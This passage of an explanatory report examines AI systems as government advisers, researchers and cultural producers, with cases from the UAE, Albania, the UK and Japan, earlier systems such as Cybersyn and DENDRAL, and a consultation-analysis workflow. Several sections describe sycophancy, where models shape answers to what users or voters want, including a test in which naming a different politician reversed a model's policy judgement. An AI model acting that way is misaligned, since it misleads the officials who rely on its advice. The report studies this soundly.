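# AI Systems as Government Advisers, Researchers and Makers of Culture: What Their Use Involves and What It Risks

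## What does it mean to give an AI system a role in government, science or culture?

Governments, laboratories and publishers have begun to give artificial intelligence (AI) systems work that civil servants, scientists and artists used to do. The systems draft policy papers and brief ministers, propose and test hypotheses, and produce music, text and images for sale. Many are built on large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a request. Giving AI systems these roles can affect the institution as well as the quality of its work, because a ministry, a journal or a gallery depends on people who can explain what they did and who stand to lose something if they did it badly.

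An AI system has a role in an institution when it is a regular part of the institution's procedures. An official who asks a chatbot to shorten a letter is using a tool occasionally, and the ministry would work as before without it. But cabinet rules might require an AI system's cost estimate before ministers discuss any spending proposal. The system would then produce the estimate whether or not anyone asked for it, and ministers could not proceed without it. The United Arab Emirates and Albania have even given AI systems formal titles in government. A system can also gain a role without any announcement, when an office uses it for so long that staff forget the older way of doing the job.

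### Five degrees of delegation

Delegation means handing all or part of a task or decision to an AI system. It helps to distinguish five degrees: tool, assistant, adviser, delegate under review and decision-maker. Suppose a housing ministry is considering paying 150 euros a month to tenants who spend more than 40 per cent of their income on rent.

When the system is used as a tool, an analyst gives it a table of incomes and rents and asks how many tenants would qualify. The analyst chose the question and can check the count. When the system is used as an assistant, it drafts the options paper, which the analyst corrects and sends out under her own name. The system has more influence in this role than it seems, because the draft determines which options appear, and the analyst can easily miss one that was left out.

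An AI adviser informs a decision that a person or body formally makes. Here it might recommend paying the subsidy only in districts with empty flats, because landlords elsewhere would raise rents and absorb the money. The minister then decides. As a delegate under review, the system sets the amount and the eligibility rules, which take effect after ten days unless the minister rejects them. As a decision-maker, it sets them and they take effect at once. People can still alter the system or switch it off, but nobody reviews its individual decisions.

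The biggest step on this scale is from adviser to delegate, because a minister who ignores a delegate's proposal has approved it, whereas ignoring advice adopts nothing. Both arrangements can satisfy a rule of human oversight, which requires that a person review an AI system's output and be able to reject it. But the rule achieves little if the reviewer falls into automation bias, accepting a machine's output without the scrutiny the same claim would get from another source. If a minister signs every recommendation unread, the AI system is in effect making the decisions, even if it is officially an adviser.

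Engineers have drawn up scales of this kind for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back through the levels used for self-driving cars to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remote-controlled undersea work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) classifies AI agents by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It lists "meaningless approvals" as an unsolved problem at the approver level. Such scales describe one user and one machine, whereas the five degrees above follow an institution's procedure and depend on who must act before an output takes effect. The same term can also mean different things in different scales. Among those that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares, one uses "consultant" for an AI system that contributes only when a person calls on it, while another uses it for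 the user when the agent is in the lead.

### How a language model or an agent produces an answer

A language model processes text as short pieces called tokens. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far, software picks one and adds it to the text, and the computation runs again. If someone asks a model with no search tool what a rent subsidy did in another city, the model continues the text in a way that its training has made probable, without looking anything up.

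That training usually has several stages. In pre-training, developers adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. In instruction tuning, they train it on example requests paired with good answers. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind people favour. The best-known method for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

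An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and can use tools such as search, code or email. Typically, a language model runs in a loop. The model may output an instruction, such as to search for rent statistics. Ordinary software carries out the instruction and adds the result to the text, from which the model produces the next step. The loop ends when the task is done or a limit is reached. The more steps a task takes, the more likely an error becomes. If each of twenty steps has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole chain has only about a two in three chance of being right. An agent can improve these odds by checking its intermediate results. If it starts from the wrong year's rent table and never checks, it will carry the error into every later figure.

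A hallucination is a false statement or invented source that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace it to ordinary statistics. A model will produce some false statements when nothing in its training separates them from similar true ones. They blame the problem's persistence on the way developers grade models. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. If a wrong answer lost a quarter of a point, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 20 per cent. They therefore propose changing the scoring of the tests that already dominate the field. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human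 raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so preference training can reward a plausible invention over an admission of ignorance.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports a mathematical proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination across all inputs. Taken at face value, the proof rules out a perfect model, but a ministry can't use it to estimate how often a particular model will be wrong about rents. The review also cites evidence that larger models can estimate with reasonable accuracy whether their answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions are right. Developers can probably make hallucination rarer through better training, but institutions should still plan for some.

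Sycophancy, a model's tendency to shape its answer to what the user seems to want or believe, is the more awkward fault in an adviser. If the minister's office asks why the subsidy will make housing cheaper, a sycophantic answer gives reasons and leaves out how landlords might respond. An early explanation was preference training. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that preference models, which developers train to predict which answer people will like, sometimes rate a sycophantic answer above a more truthful one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out the mechanism. If people favour agreement when they compare answers, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and further training against that reward strengthens the tendency to agree.

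*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) disputes that sycophancy starts in preference training. It tested three open models on three sycophancy benchmarks at every major training checkpoint and found that sycophancy was typically well established before preference training began. The two accounts are compatible if preference training amplifies a tendency that comes from earlier stages. Results from three open models can't establish where sycophancy starts in commercial systems whose training is secret. Still, cleaning up only the preference data probably won't eliminate it.

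### Accountability, trust, reliance and power

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, a narrower meaning than in everyday speech, where an "accountable" official is often just a good one. The actor has a duty to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* puts the same elements in order as an account, a debate and then consequences, which can be pleasant or unpleasant.

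In the housing subsidy example, the minister is the actor, and the forum is a parliamentary committee, an auditor or a court. If rents rise, the committee can summon the minister, ask why she followed the recommendation, and damage her career. An AI system can generate text that resembles an explanation, but it has no office, salary or reputation to lose, so someone else has to be the actor.

People often confuse trust, trustworthiness and reliance. Trust is an attitude, a readiness to depend on a system without checking it. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, which has it if it does a given task dependably under given conditions. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. One often occurs without the others. For example, an official who distrusts a system may still rely on it to meet a deadline. *Defining AI Agents* notes a risk of over-reliance even at the lowest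 level of autonomy.

Reliance on an AI system is well calibrated when it is high where the system is right and low where it is wrong. This is harder than being sceptical in general. Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions about housing eligibility and gets 90 right. An official who accepts every answer makes 90 correct decisions. If she reverses ten at random to show independence, she will on average undo nine correct decisions and fix one wrong one, leaving 82 correct. Her scepticism helps only if she applies it to the answers likely to be wrong, and she needs some knowledge of housing to identify them.

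Power concentration is a shift of effective control over collective decisions to fewer people or organisations, and it can happen without any change in formal authority. For example, if forty towns each vote on their own housing rules but all take advice from one supplier's system, a single default assumption about how landlords behave can influence all forty votes. Control can also shift within one government, for instance to a central office that writes the system's instructions.

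### Four earlier systems

Institutions faced versions of these questions long before language models. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a young engineer at Chile's state development corporation, asked the British management theorist Stafford Beer to help run the industries that Salvador Allende's socialist government was nationalising. In *Project Cybersyn*, Eden Medina describes the system they designed. A network of telex machines was to carry production figures to Santiago every day. Statistical software on one mainframe classified each unusual figure as the start of a trend, a sudden step or a passing anomaly, so that the government could attend to the industries most in need. An economic simulator and an operations room were also planned. People made decisions both before and after the software ran. Operations researchers had to study every enterprise, choose what to measure and set the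 normal range, and officials decided how to respond to a warning. Medina (2011) records in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* that the system "was never completely implemented".

Cybersyn's main test came in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike to paralyse the economy. Officials used the telex network to learn which roads were open and to direct fuel and trucks, sending 2,000 messages a day by Beer's estimate. According to *Project Cybersyn*, a set of online notes on Medina's book (not her article of the same title), this effort apparently used neither the forecasting software nor the control room. Edwards (2026) tried to measure the benefit in *Networked Information and Industrial Output*. Of twenty industrial sectors, the four that the government gave priority did on average 17 index points better than his model of the strike predicted. The evidence for a difference between priority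 and other sectors was weak (p = 0.10), and food and beverages, where coordination mattered most, gained no measurable protection. Military help with distribution also supported some of the gains, so it is hard to credit the network with all of them.

Cybersyn also started an argument about power much like today's. Beer wanted workers to control the system and build the models of their own factories, and he described his work as devolving power. The opposition saw the system as a new surveillance tool. The coup of 11 September 1973 ended the project before anyone could find out who was right.

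In the scientific cases, people handed over more of the reasoning. DENDRAL, a Stanford project that began in 1965, took on the task of finding the most plausible structure of an organic molecule from its mass spectrum (Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, 1969, *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference*). A mass spectrometer breaks molecules up and sorts the fragments by mass, and the chemist has to infer the molecule's structure from them. *DENDRAL* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993) describes the program's method as planning, generating and testing. The program derived constraints from the data, listed every arrangement of atoms that the constraints allowed, each exactly once, and then predicted a spectrum for each candidate to compare with the real one. Every exclusion had a stated reason, which is not true of a language model's output. In one demonstration,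 ten pieces of chemical information, starting with the formula C12H14O, left 47 candidates. The chemist, who had also supplied much of the information, had to choose among such candidates.

DENDRAL's makers reported that few laboratories used the whole system. When the team ran it on about a dozen published analyses, it often found structures that fitted the published constraints but that the papers had not mentioned. In all but one case, though, the chemist's original answer was right. The team concluded that helping problem solvers was a more realistic goal than doing their jobs for them.

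The robot scientist Adam did a larger share of the job. King, Rowland and colleagues, who described it in *The Automation of Science* (2009), built it to study baker's yeast, particularly "orphan" enzymes, whose genes nobody had identified. In each cycle, according to Scientific American, Adam formed a hypothesis about which gene was responsible, used a model of yeast metabolism to deduce what an experiment should show, ran the experiment with laboratory robotics and compared the results with its prediction. Discover's *I, for One, Welcome Our New Robot Scientist Overlords* reports that Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12.

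People chose the question and supplied the yeast strains and the database. The University of Cambridge credits two of its biologists with helping to build the metabolic model, designing the basic format of the experiments and analysing the hypotheses. The team then repeated the work by hand before endorsing the conclusions. On the scale above, Adam was a delegate under review. Its work was unusually well documented. *The Automation of Science* describes a formal record of more than 10,000 units of research.

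In art, the long-running example is AARON, a series of drawing programs that the British-born painter Harold Cohen developed from 1972 until shortly before his death in 2016. He began by asking what minimum conditions make a set of marks function as an image. The early programs made abstract drawings. AARON drew rocks, plants and people in the 1980s, then added interiors and colour, and returned to abstraction in the 2000s. The program composed each picture without Cohen's intervention, and machines put the results on paper. But Cohen wrote the rules for each new kind of subject and exhibited the work as his own, and development effectively stopped when he died.

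Cohen could answer for AARON because he had written it. A minister who adopts a language model's recommendation is much further removed from how it was produced, as is a scientist who publishes a model's analysis or a label that sells a generated song. The three fields are worth considering together because they share this difficulty. Government produces the decisions a society acts on, science produces much of what it believes, and culture shapes much of what it values. Each relies on identifiable people to answer for the results, whether to a parliament, to other researchers, or to critics and audiences. The fields also influence one another. A flawed study of rents can become evidence for next year's housing subsidy, and a song about eviction can affect whether voters support that subsidy.

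## Which governments already take advice from AI systems?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has gone furthest in giving AI a formal advisory role. In September 2026 its Cabinet adopted a system that assesses the proposals ministers discuss and recommends what to do. Albania has an AI "minister", but there is little public evidence that it does more than a chatbot on a government website. The United Kingdom has given no AI system a comparable title, but its officials and politicians use language models for research and drafting, often without telling the public. Outsiders can confirm only part of what governments have announced, and they know about much of the everyday use only from surveys, press reports and software that detects AI-written text.

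### The United Arab Emirates' cabinet adviser

On 20 June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the Cabinet in January 2026. According to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*, it would also join the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. It would analyse their decisions immediately and give technical advice. The term "advisory member" suggests that it would not vote. The announcement did not specify whether the system could read board papers, speak in meetings or ask for an objection to be recorded in the minutes, as a human adviser usually can.

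On 2 September 2026, the UAE Cabinet approved the Cabinet AI Advisor. The government's own account, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, describes 32 specialised AI advisers that assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject before the Cabinet, compare it with practice abroad and with national priorities, and present recommendations. The system is also meant to work with ministers around the clock to follow up on decisions. The government did not explain how the system relates to the advisory member promised for January, or what that member had done since.

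The advisers draw on "an approved set of inputs and sources". Officials can check this list, which is an advantage over a chatbot that takes whatever it finds on the web, but whoever approves the list gains influence. If the UAE were considering a rent subsidy and the list included ministry statistics but no surveys of tenants, all 32 advisers could miss the same problem. Their agreement also adds little if they run on one underlying model and read the same sources, and the government has not disclosed whether they do.

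At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved a potentially more consequential system for issuing Cabinet decisions "within a governed framework" with the support of AI agents and the Cabinet AI Advisor. Its stated purpose is to keep work going and make decisions quickly. The software might draft and circulate decisions that ministers have already made, which would make it an assistant. Or it might prepare decisions between meetings and have them take effect unless a minister objects, which would make it a delegate under review. The aim of keeping work going fits the second reading slightly better, but it is weak evidence.

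The government said that the Cabinet AI Advisor protects confidential matters and meets national cybersecurity standards. It did not name the model or the supplier, describe any test for errors, or say who signs decisions or how a minister can stop one. A parliament or court would need most of this to work out who was responsible for a bad decision.

The government also claims that AI makes lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster. In April 2025 the Cabinet created a Regulatory Intelligence Office to bring AI into legislative research and drafting. Middle East AI News, which discloses that it used AI to help write its report, presents the 70 per cent both as the project's goal and as its result. Even if it is a result, the figure is ambiguous. If a law used to take ten months, cutting the time by 70 per cent would bring it down to three months, while increasing the speed by 70 per cent would bring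 it down to just under six. "Up to" also means that the figure describes the best case. Nobody outside the government can check the claim without a list of laws with their start and finish dates, and the figure doesn't measure the quality of the laws.

### Albania's virtual minister

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, introduced Diella, an AI system, as minister of state for artificial intelligence on 11 September 2025. He put it in charge of public procurement and promised that tenders would be "100% incorruptible". Albania's National Agency for Information Society had developed Diella with Microsoft as a virtual assistant for e-Albania, the country's public services portal.

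The case for this is easy to understand in a country where one in four users of public services admitted to paying a bribe in the previous year, according to the European Union's security studies institute (EUISS, 2025). Software doesn't have the family ties that might lead an official to favour a bidder, but people still choose its data and instructions. In *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, Brojka (2026) warns that a system trained on past tenders with hidden corruption would go on favouring the same bidders and make the results look legitimate.

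A week after the announcement, Diella addressed parliament for three minutes from two large screens. Semini (2025), in *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*, reports that opposition members banged on their tables and boycotted the vote on the Cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber. The opposition argued that the government would use the system to hide corruption but did not explain how.

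That vote did not settle whether software can hold ministerial office, sign an order or answer a summons. The avatar argued that the constitution speaks of duties and "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood", but Diella cannot face consequences for neglecting those duties. According to EUISS, the government's position is that elected officials formally retain decision-making power and supervise the system, which would make Diella an adviser with the title of minister.

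Diella's powers over procurement are also unclear. In 2024, before Diella became a minister, Albania amended its procurement law to let AI help draft requests for proposals, support electronic auctions, automate the suspension of tenders after a complaint and monitor contracts. Brojka points out that the amendments do not specify the type of system, how the state will monitor it, or which institution is liable when something goes wrong. She also understands that AKSHI will buy a different AI system for procurement, in which case Diella would not handle tenders despite being the minister responsible for them. AKSHI had not answered her questions on liability and monitoring when she published in May 2026.

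*Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025), by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, describes the plan for Diella in more detail. The system would help to draft the terms of reference, set eligibility criteria and price limits, and check that bidders' documents were complete. A human procurement expert would review its recommendation at each stage. The list does not include choosing the winner, but the earlier stages can still decide a tender. If the criteria require ten years' experience of a kind that only one local company has, the outcome is settled before any bids are opened.

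Diella's documented role is much more modest. As a virtual assistant, it has helped people navigate e-Albania and obtain documents, and as a minister it has given speeches and appeared at events. Besmir Semanaj, an Albanian IT expert, told Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, that there was no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker. EUISS found several indications that Diella runs on OpenAI's models and Microsoft's cloud, but no official document that confirms it.

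A less famous Albanian project may involve more of the actual work of government. EUISS reports that in 2023 AKSHI opened a €2.6 million tender for using AI to align Albanian law with EU law, and Rama arranged to use ChatGPT to translate and help incorporate thousands of pages of legislation. A poor translation could change what a law requires, and would be harder to notice than a speech by an avatar.

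Diella has also led to a lawsuit. The actor Anila Bisha, whose face and voice the avatar uses, says she signed a one-year contract in December 2024 for the e-Albania assistant only, and that nobody told her she would become a minister. She is seeking €1 million in damages from defendants who include Rama, the Council of Ministers and AKSHI. According to Shehu, legal experts think the case is mainly about personal data, since Albanian law protects a person's image and voice against use beyond the agreed purpose. The government says the claim has no basis. The Administrative Court scheduled a hearing for 23 February 2026 on Bisha's request to suspend the use of her likeness until it rules.

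AKSHI also faces a more serious legal case. In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption court ordered measures including house arrest against senior AKSHI officials, whom prosecutors are investigating for alleged corruption and abuse of office. The case reportedly concerns irregular tenders for digital infrastructure and services. It is separate from Bisha's lawsuit and proves nothing about Diella. But the agency responsible for an anti-corruption system is itself under investigation over procurement, and the public will find it hard to trust that system if they can't trust the people who configure it.

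In October 2025 Rama announced an AI assistant for each of the 83 members of parliament from his Socialist Party, saying that Diella was "pregnant" with them. According to McCarthy Tétrault, the assistants would transcribe sessions, brief members on what they missed, draw on knowledge of EU law and suggest responses during debates. The government expected them to be working by the end of 2026. Suggesting what to say in a debate is political advice, and under this plan only the governing party's members would get it.

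### Everyday use in the United Kingdom

In April 2025 the Financial Times ran a story headlined "UAE set to use AI to write laws in world first". According to Dunn (2026), in *The silent coup*, British officials shared the story with amusement because an act of parliament already contained text from a language model, a fact they had decided not to publicise. Dunn's account relies largely on anonymous sources, so it is better evidence that such use occurs than of how common it is.

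The broadest figures come from the Cabinet Office's *Civil Service People Survey 2025* (2026), which drew 343,961 responses from 102 organisations, a response rate of 59 per cent. For the first time, it included a question about how much time staff thought they had saved by using AI tools. In the median organisation, 27 per cent of respondents reported saving at least an hour a week. Press reports treated this as the share of all respondents, but the median counts a small agency as much as the tax authority.

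The share of staff reporting time savings from AI varied by department. It was 57 per cent at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and 22 per cent at both the tax authority and the Department for Work and Pensions. In *People Survey 2025*, Dunton (2026) reports that it was at least half at the Treasury and 6.5 per cent at the Scottish Courts and Tribunals Service. The savings therefore seem to be more common in departments that do a lot of policy work. However, these are people's own estimates, and the question did not ask what they used AI for. The 27 per cent could include an official who uses AI to tidy up meeting notes, but would exclude one who has a chatbot write every briefing and saves no time.

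Some government bodies openly acknowledge using AI. In a written reply to Lord Brooke, quoted in The New European's *Are government ministers turning to AI?*, a minister said that staff had AI tools to help draft answers to parliamentary questions and that the government had no specific policy on their use for this purpose. Policy officials review the answers and ministers sign them off. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2025), which scrutinises departments' impact assessments, has published an account of its own use. The committee says AI can check whether an assessment follows the Treasury's method but cannot judge whether the assumptions are defensible. It is considering training a system on its past opinions, but admits that this might only teach the system to imitate its house style more convincingly.

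Politicians tend to be less forthcoming about using AI. In November 2026 the Mail on Sunday photographed an aide to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, using ChatGPT on a train while working on a speech to Welsh Labour members in Llandudno. According to HeadTopics' *Whitehall AI Survey Reveals Civil Servant Usage Amid Speechwriter Controversy*, an aggregator's version of the Mail's reporting, the chatbot recommended an emotive passage about lost working men's clubs and choirs. David Jones, a former Conservative cabinet minister, saw nothing inherently wrong with using AI to prepare a speech, but asked whether the public was hearing Burnham's convictions or a computer's guess at what voters wanted to hear. This is a worry about sycophancy in which the AI's output is meant to please voters rather than the user. Coverage of the row also presented the survey as new, although the Cabinet Office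 had first published the results in February.

Burnham's aide was hardly an exception. The Economist's *AI-written speeches are taking over politics* estimates that AI drafts one in ten of the words spoken in British parliamentary debates, up from almost none in 2024. When the magazine asked the heaviest users about this, most responded with surprise and denial. LBC's *Are politicians allowed to use AI?* reports that researchers at Edinburgh Napier and Chalmers universities found AI-assisted content in 243 of 4,200 Westminster speeches, or just under 6 per cent, by looking for words and phrases typical of language models. The first figure is a share of words and the second is a share of speeches, so they can't be compared directly, but the two different methods both point to substantial use.

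### What "7 per cent of documents" means

On 2 December 2026, The Telegraph published a test of 260 British government documents from the previous four months. According to the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty, the journalists used Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, and found that 7 per cent of the documents were wholly or partly written by AI. Pangram estimated that AI wrote 85 per cent of the text in one Ministry of Defence paper and more than 70 per cent in some papers from the foreign and environment ministries.

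Seven per cent of 260 is about 18 documents. How many of those 18 really contain AI text depends on the false-positive rate, the share of human-written documents that the detector wrongly flags. If *p* is the true share of documents with AI text, *r* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* is the false-positive rate, then

flagged share = *r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*).

The first case assumes that the detector catches everything, so *r* is 1. A flagged share of 7 per cent then gives the following results.

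| False-positive rate | Wrong flags | Correct flags | True share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0 | 18 | 7.0% |
| 1% | 2 | 16 | 6.1% |
| 5% | 13 | 5 | 2.1% |

If a detector wrongly flagged 5 per cent of human-written documents, most of the documents it flagged would be human-written, because there are far more of those than AI-written ones.

Pangram's false-positive rate appears to be far lower. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, ran it on 5,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT and got one false flag, a rate of 0.02 per cent (the confidence interval reaches 0.11 per cent). In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period. The Telegraph's category of "wholly or partly" AI is harder to apply accurately,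 though. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports a much higher false-positive rate for Pangram on essays from before ChatGPT when "mixed" labels count as AI use. The best check would be to run the same test on similar Whitehall papers from 2021.

Any AI-written documents that the detector missed would make the estimate too low. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that Pangram 4.1 caught 96.7 per cent of fully AI-written texts, a rate that would barely change the result. But Nakajima and Mizuno found that an earlier version missed most abstracts rewritten by Muse Glimmer, an open model that Meta released in August 2026. If the detector caught only half the AI-written documents and flagged no human-written ones, the true share would be 14 per cent, or about 36 documents. The Telegraph's 7 per cent is probably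 closer to a minimum than a maximum, if the "partly" category is reliable on government prose.

Even a perfect detector would not show how many papers contain AI advice, because it examines the prose and not where the ideas came from. If an official works out a rent policy herself and has a model rewrite the paper, the detector may flag nearly all of it. If she asks a model what to recommend and writes up the answer in her own words, the paper may pass as human-written. When Pangram flagged a long manifesto by Mainstream, a Labour group linked to Burnham, as mostly AI-written, the group said a co-author had used Claude to give a consistent style to sections that two people had drafted independently. Mint's *Is AI writing taking over Westminster?*, which reports this explanation, argues that such use is still a problem because writing forces people to tighten their arguments, and polished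 AI prose can hide that they haven't.

The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, rejects the percentages as a way of thinking about the issue. He argues in LBC's *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction* that AI should do basic research and writing so that public servants can concentrate on judgement and advice. That aim is reasonable for a standard letter but less convincing for an options paper, where deciding what to research and which options to include already takes judgement.

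### Traces and surveys elsewhere

Detectors have also found signs of AI writing in other governments. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran the detector Pangram on 3,068 public documents from ten American and Chinese government-related sources. In 2021, before most people had access to language models, the share of text flagged was close to zero in all ten, which suggests that Pangram does not mistake human-written official prose for AI writing. By 2026 the average was 5 per cent for the American sources and 7 per cent for the Chinese ones, with wide margins of error.

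The countries differed more in where AI text appeared than in how much there was. In the United States it was most common in an army journal and in news from the defence research agency DARPA, and there was none in White House science policy releases or AI-related entries in the Federal Register. In China two of the highest figures were for the internet regulator, at 13 per cent, and the science ministry, at 11 per cent, both of which make or administer policy. The samples are small, with only five White House releases for 2026, and there is little independent evidence on how well Pangram handles Chinese. Pangram also helped to fund the study. Atkinson and O'Bryan advise against confident claims about individual documents, which is a reason to be careful with the 85 per cent figure for the British defence paper.

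Other governments are more open about their use of AI. Japan's Digital Agency runs an AI platform called Gennai that is available to about 180,000 officials. In a survey with 6,439 valid responses, users reported saving an average of 110 minutes a week, though about a third said their working time had barely changed, according to UA.News' *In Japan, AI saved civil servants 110 minutes of work per week*. The benefits officials mentioned included faster first drafts and searches through large sets of documents. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, was unapologetic when a newspaper revealed that AI had written many of his social media posts, including one commemorating a plane crash.

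### How much each government has delegated

None of these cases clearly goes beyond adviser on the five-degree scale from tool to decision-maker, though one, the UAE's system for issuing decisions, might.

| Case | Likely degree | Announced | Documented | Not publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE Cabinet AI Advisor | Adviser | 32 advisers to assess proposals | Cabinet approval | Model, error rate, effect on decisions |
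| UAE system for issuing decisions | Assistant or delegate under review | AI support within a "governed framework" | Cabinet approval | Who must act before a decision takes effect |
| Diella | Assistant, perhaps later adviser | Responsibility for public tenders | Help on e-Albania, speeches | Legal powers, role in any actual tender |
| Albanian MPs' assistants | Assistant and adviser | 83 assistants by the end of 2026 | The plan itself | Whether they work, who controls them |
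| UK officials' everyday use | Tool or assistant, sometimes perhaps adviser | Access to drafting tools, with human review | Reported time savings, flagged text | How often AI changes a recommendation |
| Japan's Gennai | Tool or assistant | Access for about 180,000 officials | Survey of users | Influence on policy |

Giving an AI system more formal authority doesn't necessarily give it more influence. Diella has a ministerial title but may never have affected a contract, while a chatbot without one can influence which options a British minister considers by helping to draft the options paper. The UAE's arrangement has the advantage that ministers know when a recommendation comes from the Cabinet AI Advisor and can discount it if they have doubts. A British minister may not know that AI was involved in the options paper, and the senior official who cleared it may not know either if a junior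 colleague wrote the first draft.

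## What does it take to build an AI adviser into policy work?

Most of the work of building an AI adviser into policy-making is outside the model itself. Officials have to decide what the system will do, which documents it may use, how it should group what it finds, how much of its output people will check and who will sign the result. Public consultations are a good example, because governments already use language models to analyse them and have published some of the errors.

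Suppose the housing ministry consults the public on its plan to pay 150 euros a month to tenants with high rents, and 10,000 people reply in writing. The minister wants to know within a month what they object to. In Britain, the Incubator for AI, a government team that builds AI tools, estimates that central government receives about 23 million answers to consultation questions a year, and that analysing them by hand takes 75,000 working days and costs £20 million. The team's tool, Consult, sorts the answers into themes.

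### Choosing the task and the method

The head of policy should define the task narrowly enough that other people can check the result, such as sorting consultation replies into themes, counting how many raise each one and quoting examples. Others could not check an answer to a broader question such as what the public wants, because people choose whether to reply and a campaign can organise thousands of similar answers. The ministry's lawyers should also agree to the plan before work starts. In its official record of Consult, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) mentions legal concerns about using AI while making sure that officials properly read and consider every reply.

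The ministry then has to choose a method. According to Leam (2026), Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle's *AI archetypes for policy analysis* compared four methods of thematic analysis on 63 United Nations policy documents about AI. In thematic analysis, an analyst labels meaningful passages with codes and groups the codes into themes.

| Method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Five experts reading by hand | The deepest reading, including unstated assumptions | Too slow for very large collections |
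| Topic model, which finds words that tend to occur together | 14 rough topics | No quotations to support them |
| Custom version of GPT-4 with a written protocol | 713 codes with quotations, from which the researchers built 12 themes | Followed instructions inconsistently and needed checking throughout |
| Script sending each document to a GPT model | 473 codes with quotations and 57 overlapping themes, later cut to 9 | Treated each document separately, so people had to merge the themes |

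All four methods found the same core subjects, such as human rights and security, and Turobov and Coyle concluded that no technical criterion could determine which method was best. Even the automated script used rules that people had written to reduce 57 themes to nine. The housing ministry would also have to decide which themes to merge. If it counts "landlords will raise rents" and "the money will end up with landlords" separately, each might rank fourth, but as a single theme they might rank first. Turobov and Coyle therefore want each department's accountable officer to approve the method. As the default, they recommend the second-to-last method in the table, in which the model does the first coding and analysts develop the themes.

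Technical facts still narrow the choice. Five experts can't read 10,000 replies closely in a month, and a ministry that forbids sending documents to an outside company can't use a commercial model on the company's servers. But measurements can't determine how much depth a ministry should give up for speed. The study used a 2024 model on one collection of formal documents, so its list of faults may already be out of date, but its point about who writes the merging rules doesn't depend on how good the model is.

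### Preparing the documents and the instructions

Staff next gather the web forms, emails and letters, remove duplicates and give each reply a number. If they leave out the handwritten letters, they may miss the views of many older tenants. Some replies will contain names or details of an illness, and the ministry's data protection officer has to decide what to remove and where the rest may be sent. Consult used GPT-4o inside the government's own cloud environment, and DSIT states that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI could see the replies or train models on them. Each department using Consult must still complete its own data protection assessment.

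The analysts also need to know what retrieval-augmented generation can and can't do. In this method, software searches a collection for the passages most relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. An early version of Redbox, a British government chatbot, worked this way, according to NHS England's *Redbox Copilot*. Retrieval suits a question such as "What did students say about deposits?" but not counting. If the software passes on the 20 most relevant passages, the model can't count how many of the other replies make the same point. The system has to process all 10,000 replies to produce the counts.

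Consult does this with a chain of instructions to the model. It adds background to the consultation question, classifies each reply as for or against the proposal, and extracts themes from batches of replies. It then merges similar themes, rewrites them in neutral language, and assigns themes to every reply, giving a reason for its choice. An error early in the chain can affect every later step, so an official who knows the policy should read every instruction and approve the list of themes before the system assigns them to replies.

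Small changes to an AI adviser's instructions can change its answer. In tests for AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, researchers told a model that its answer was for a prominent politician from either Germany's centre-left or centre-right party. In one example, switching the politician reversed the model's judgement of which policy the evidence most strongly supported, even though the prompt asked for an evidence-based answer. Other cases showed no such effect, and the tests were too small to establish how common it is. Still, leaving the minister's name and opinions out of the instructions takes no extra work and removes one cause of sycophancy.

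Approving the themes is difficult. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested the tool on a live Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Officials split a theme covering all legally protected characteristics into a separate theme for each, because they knew which decisions the analysis would inform. They found the work exhausting, partly because they couldn't edit the themes after approving them. They later felt they had changed too much, and that the tool's original long list already covered many replies they had marked as "Other". The housing ministry could avoid some of these problems by testing its list on a few hundred replies before approving it.

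### Checking the output

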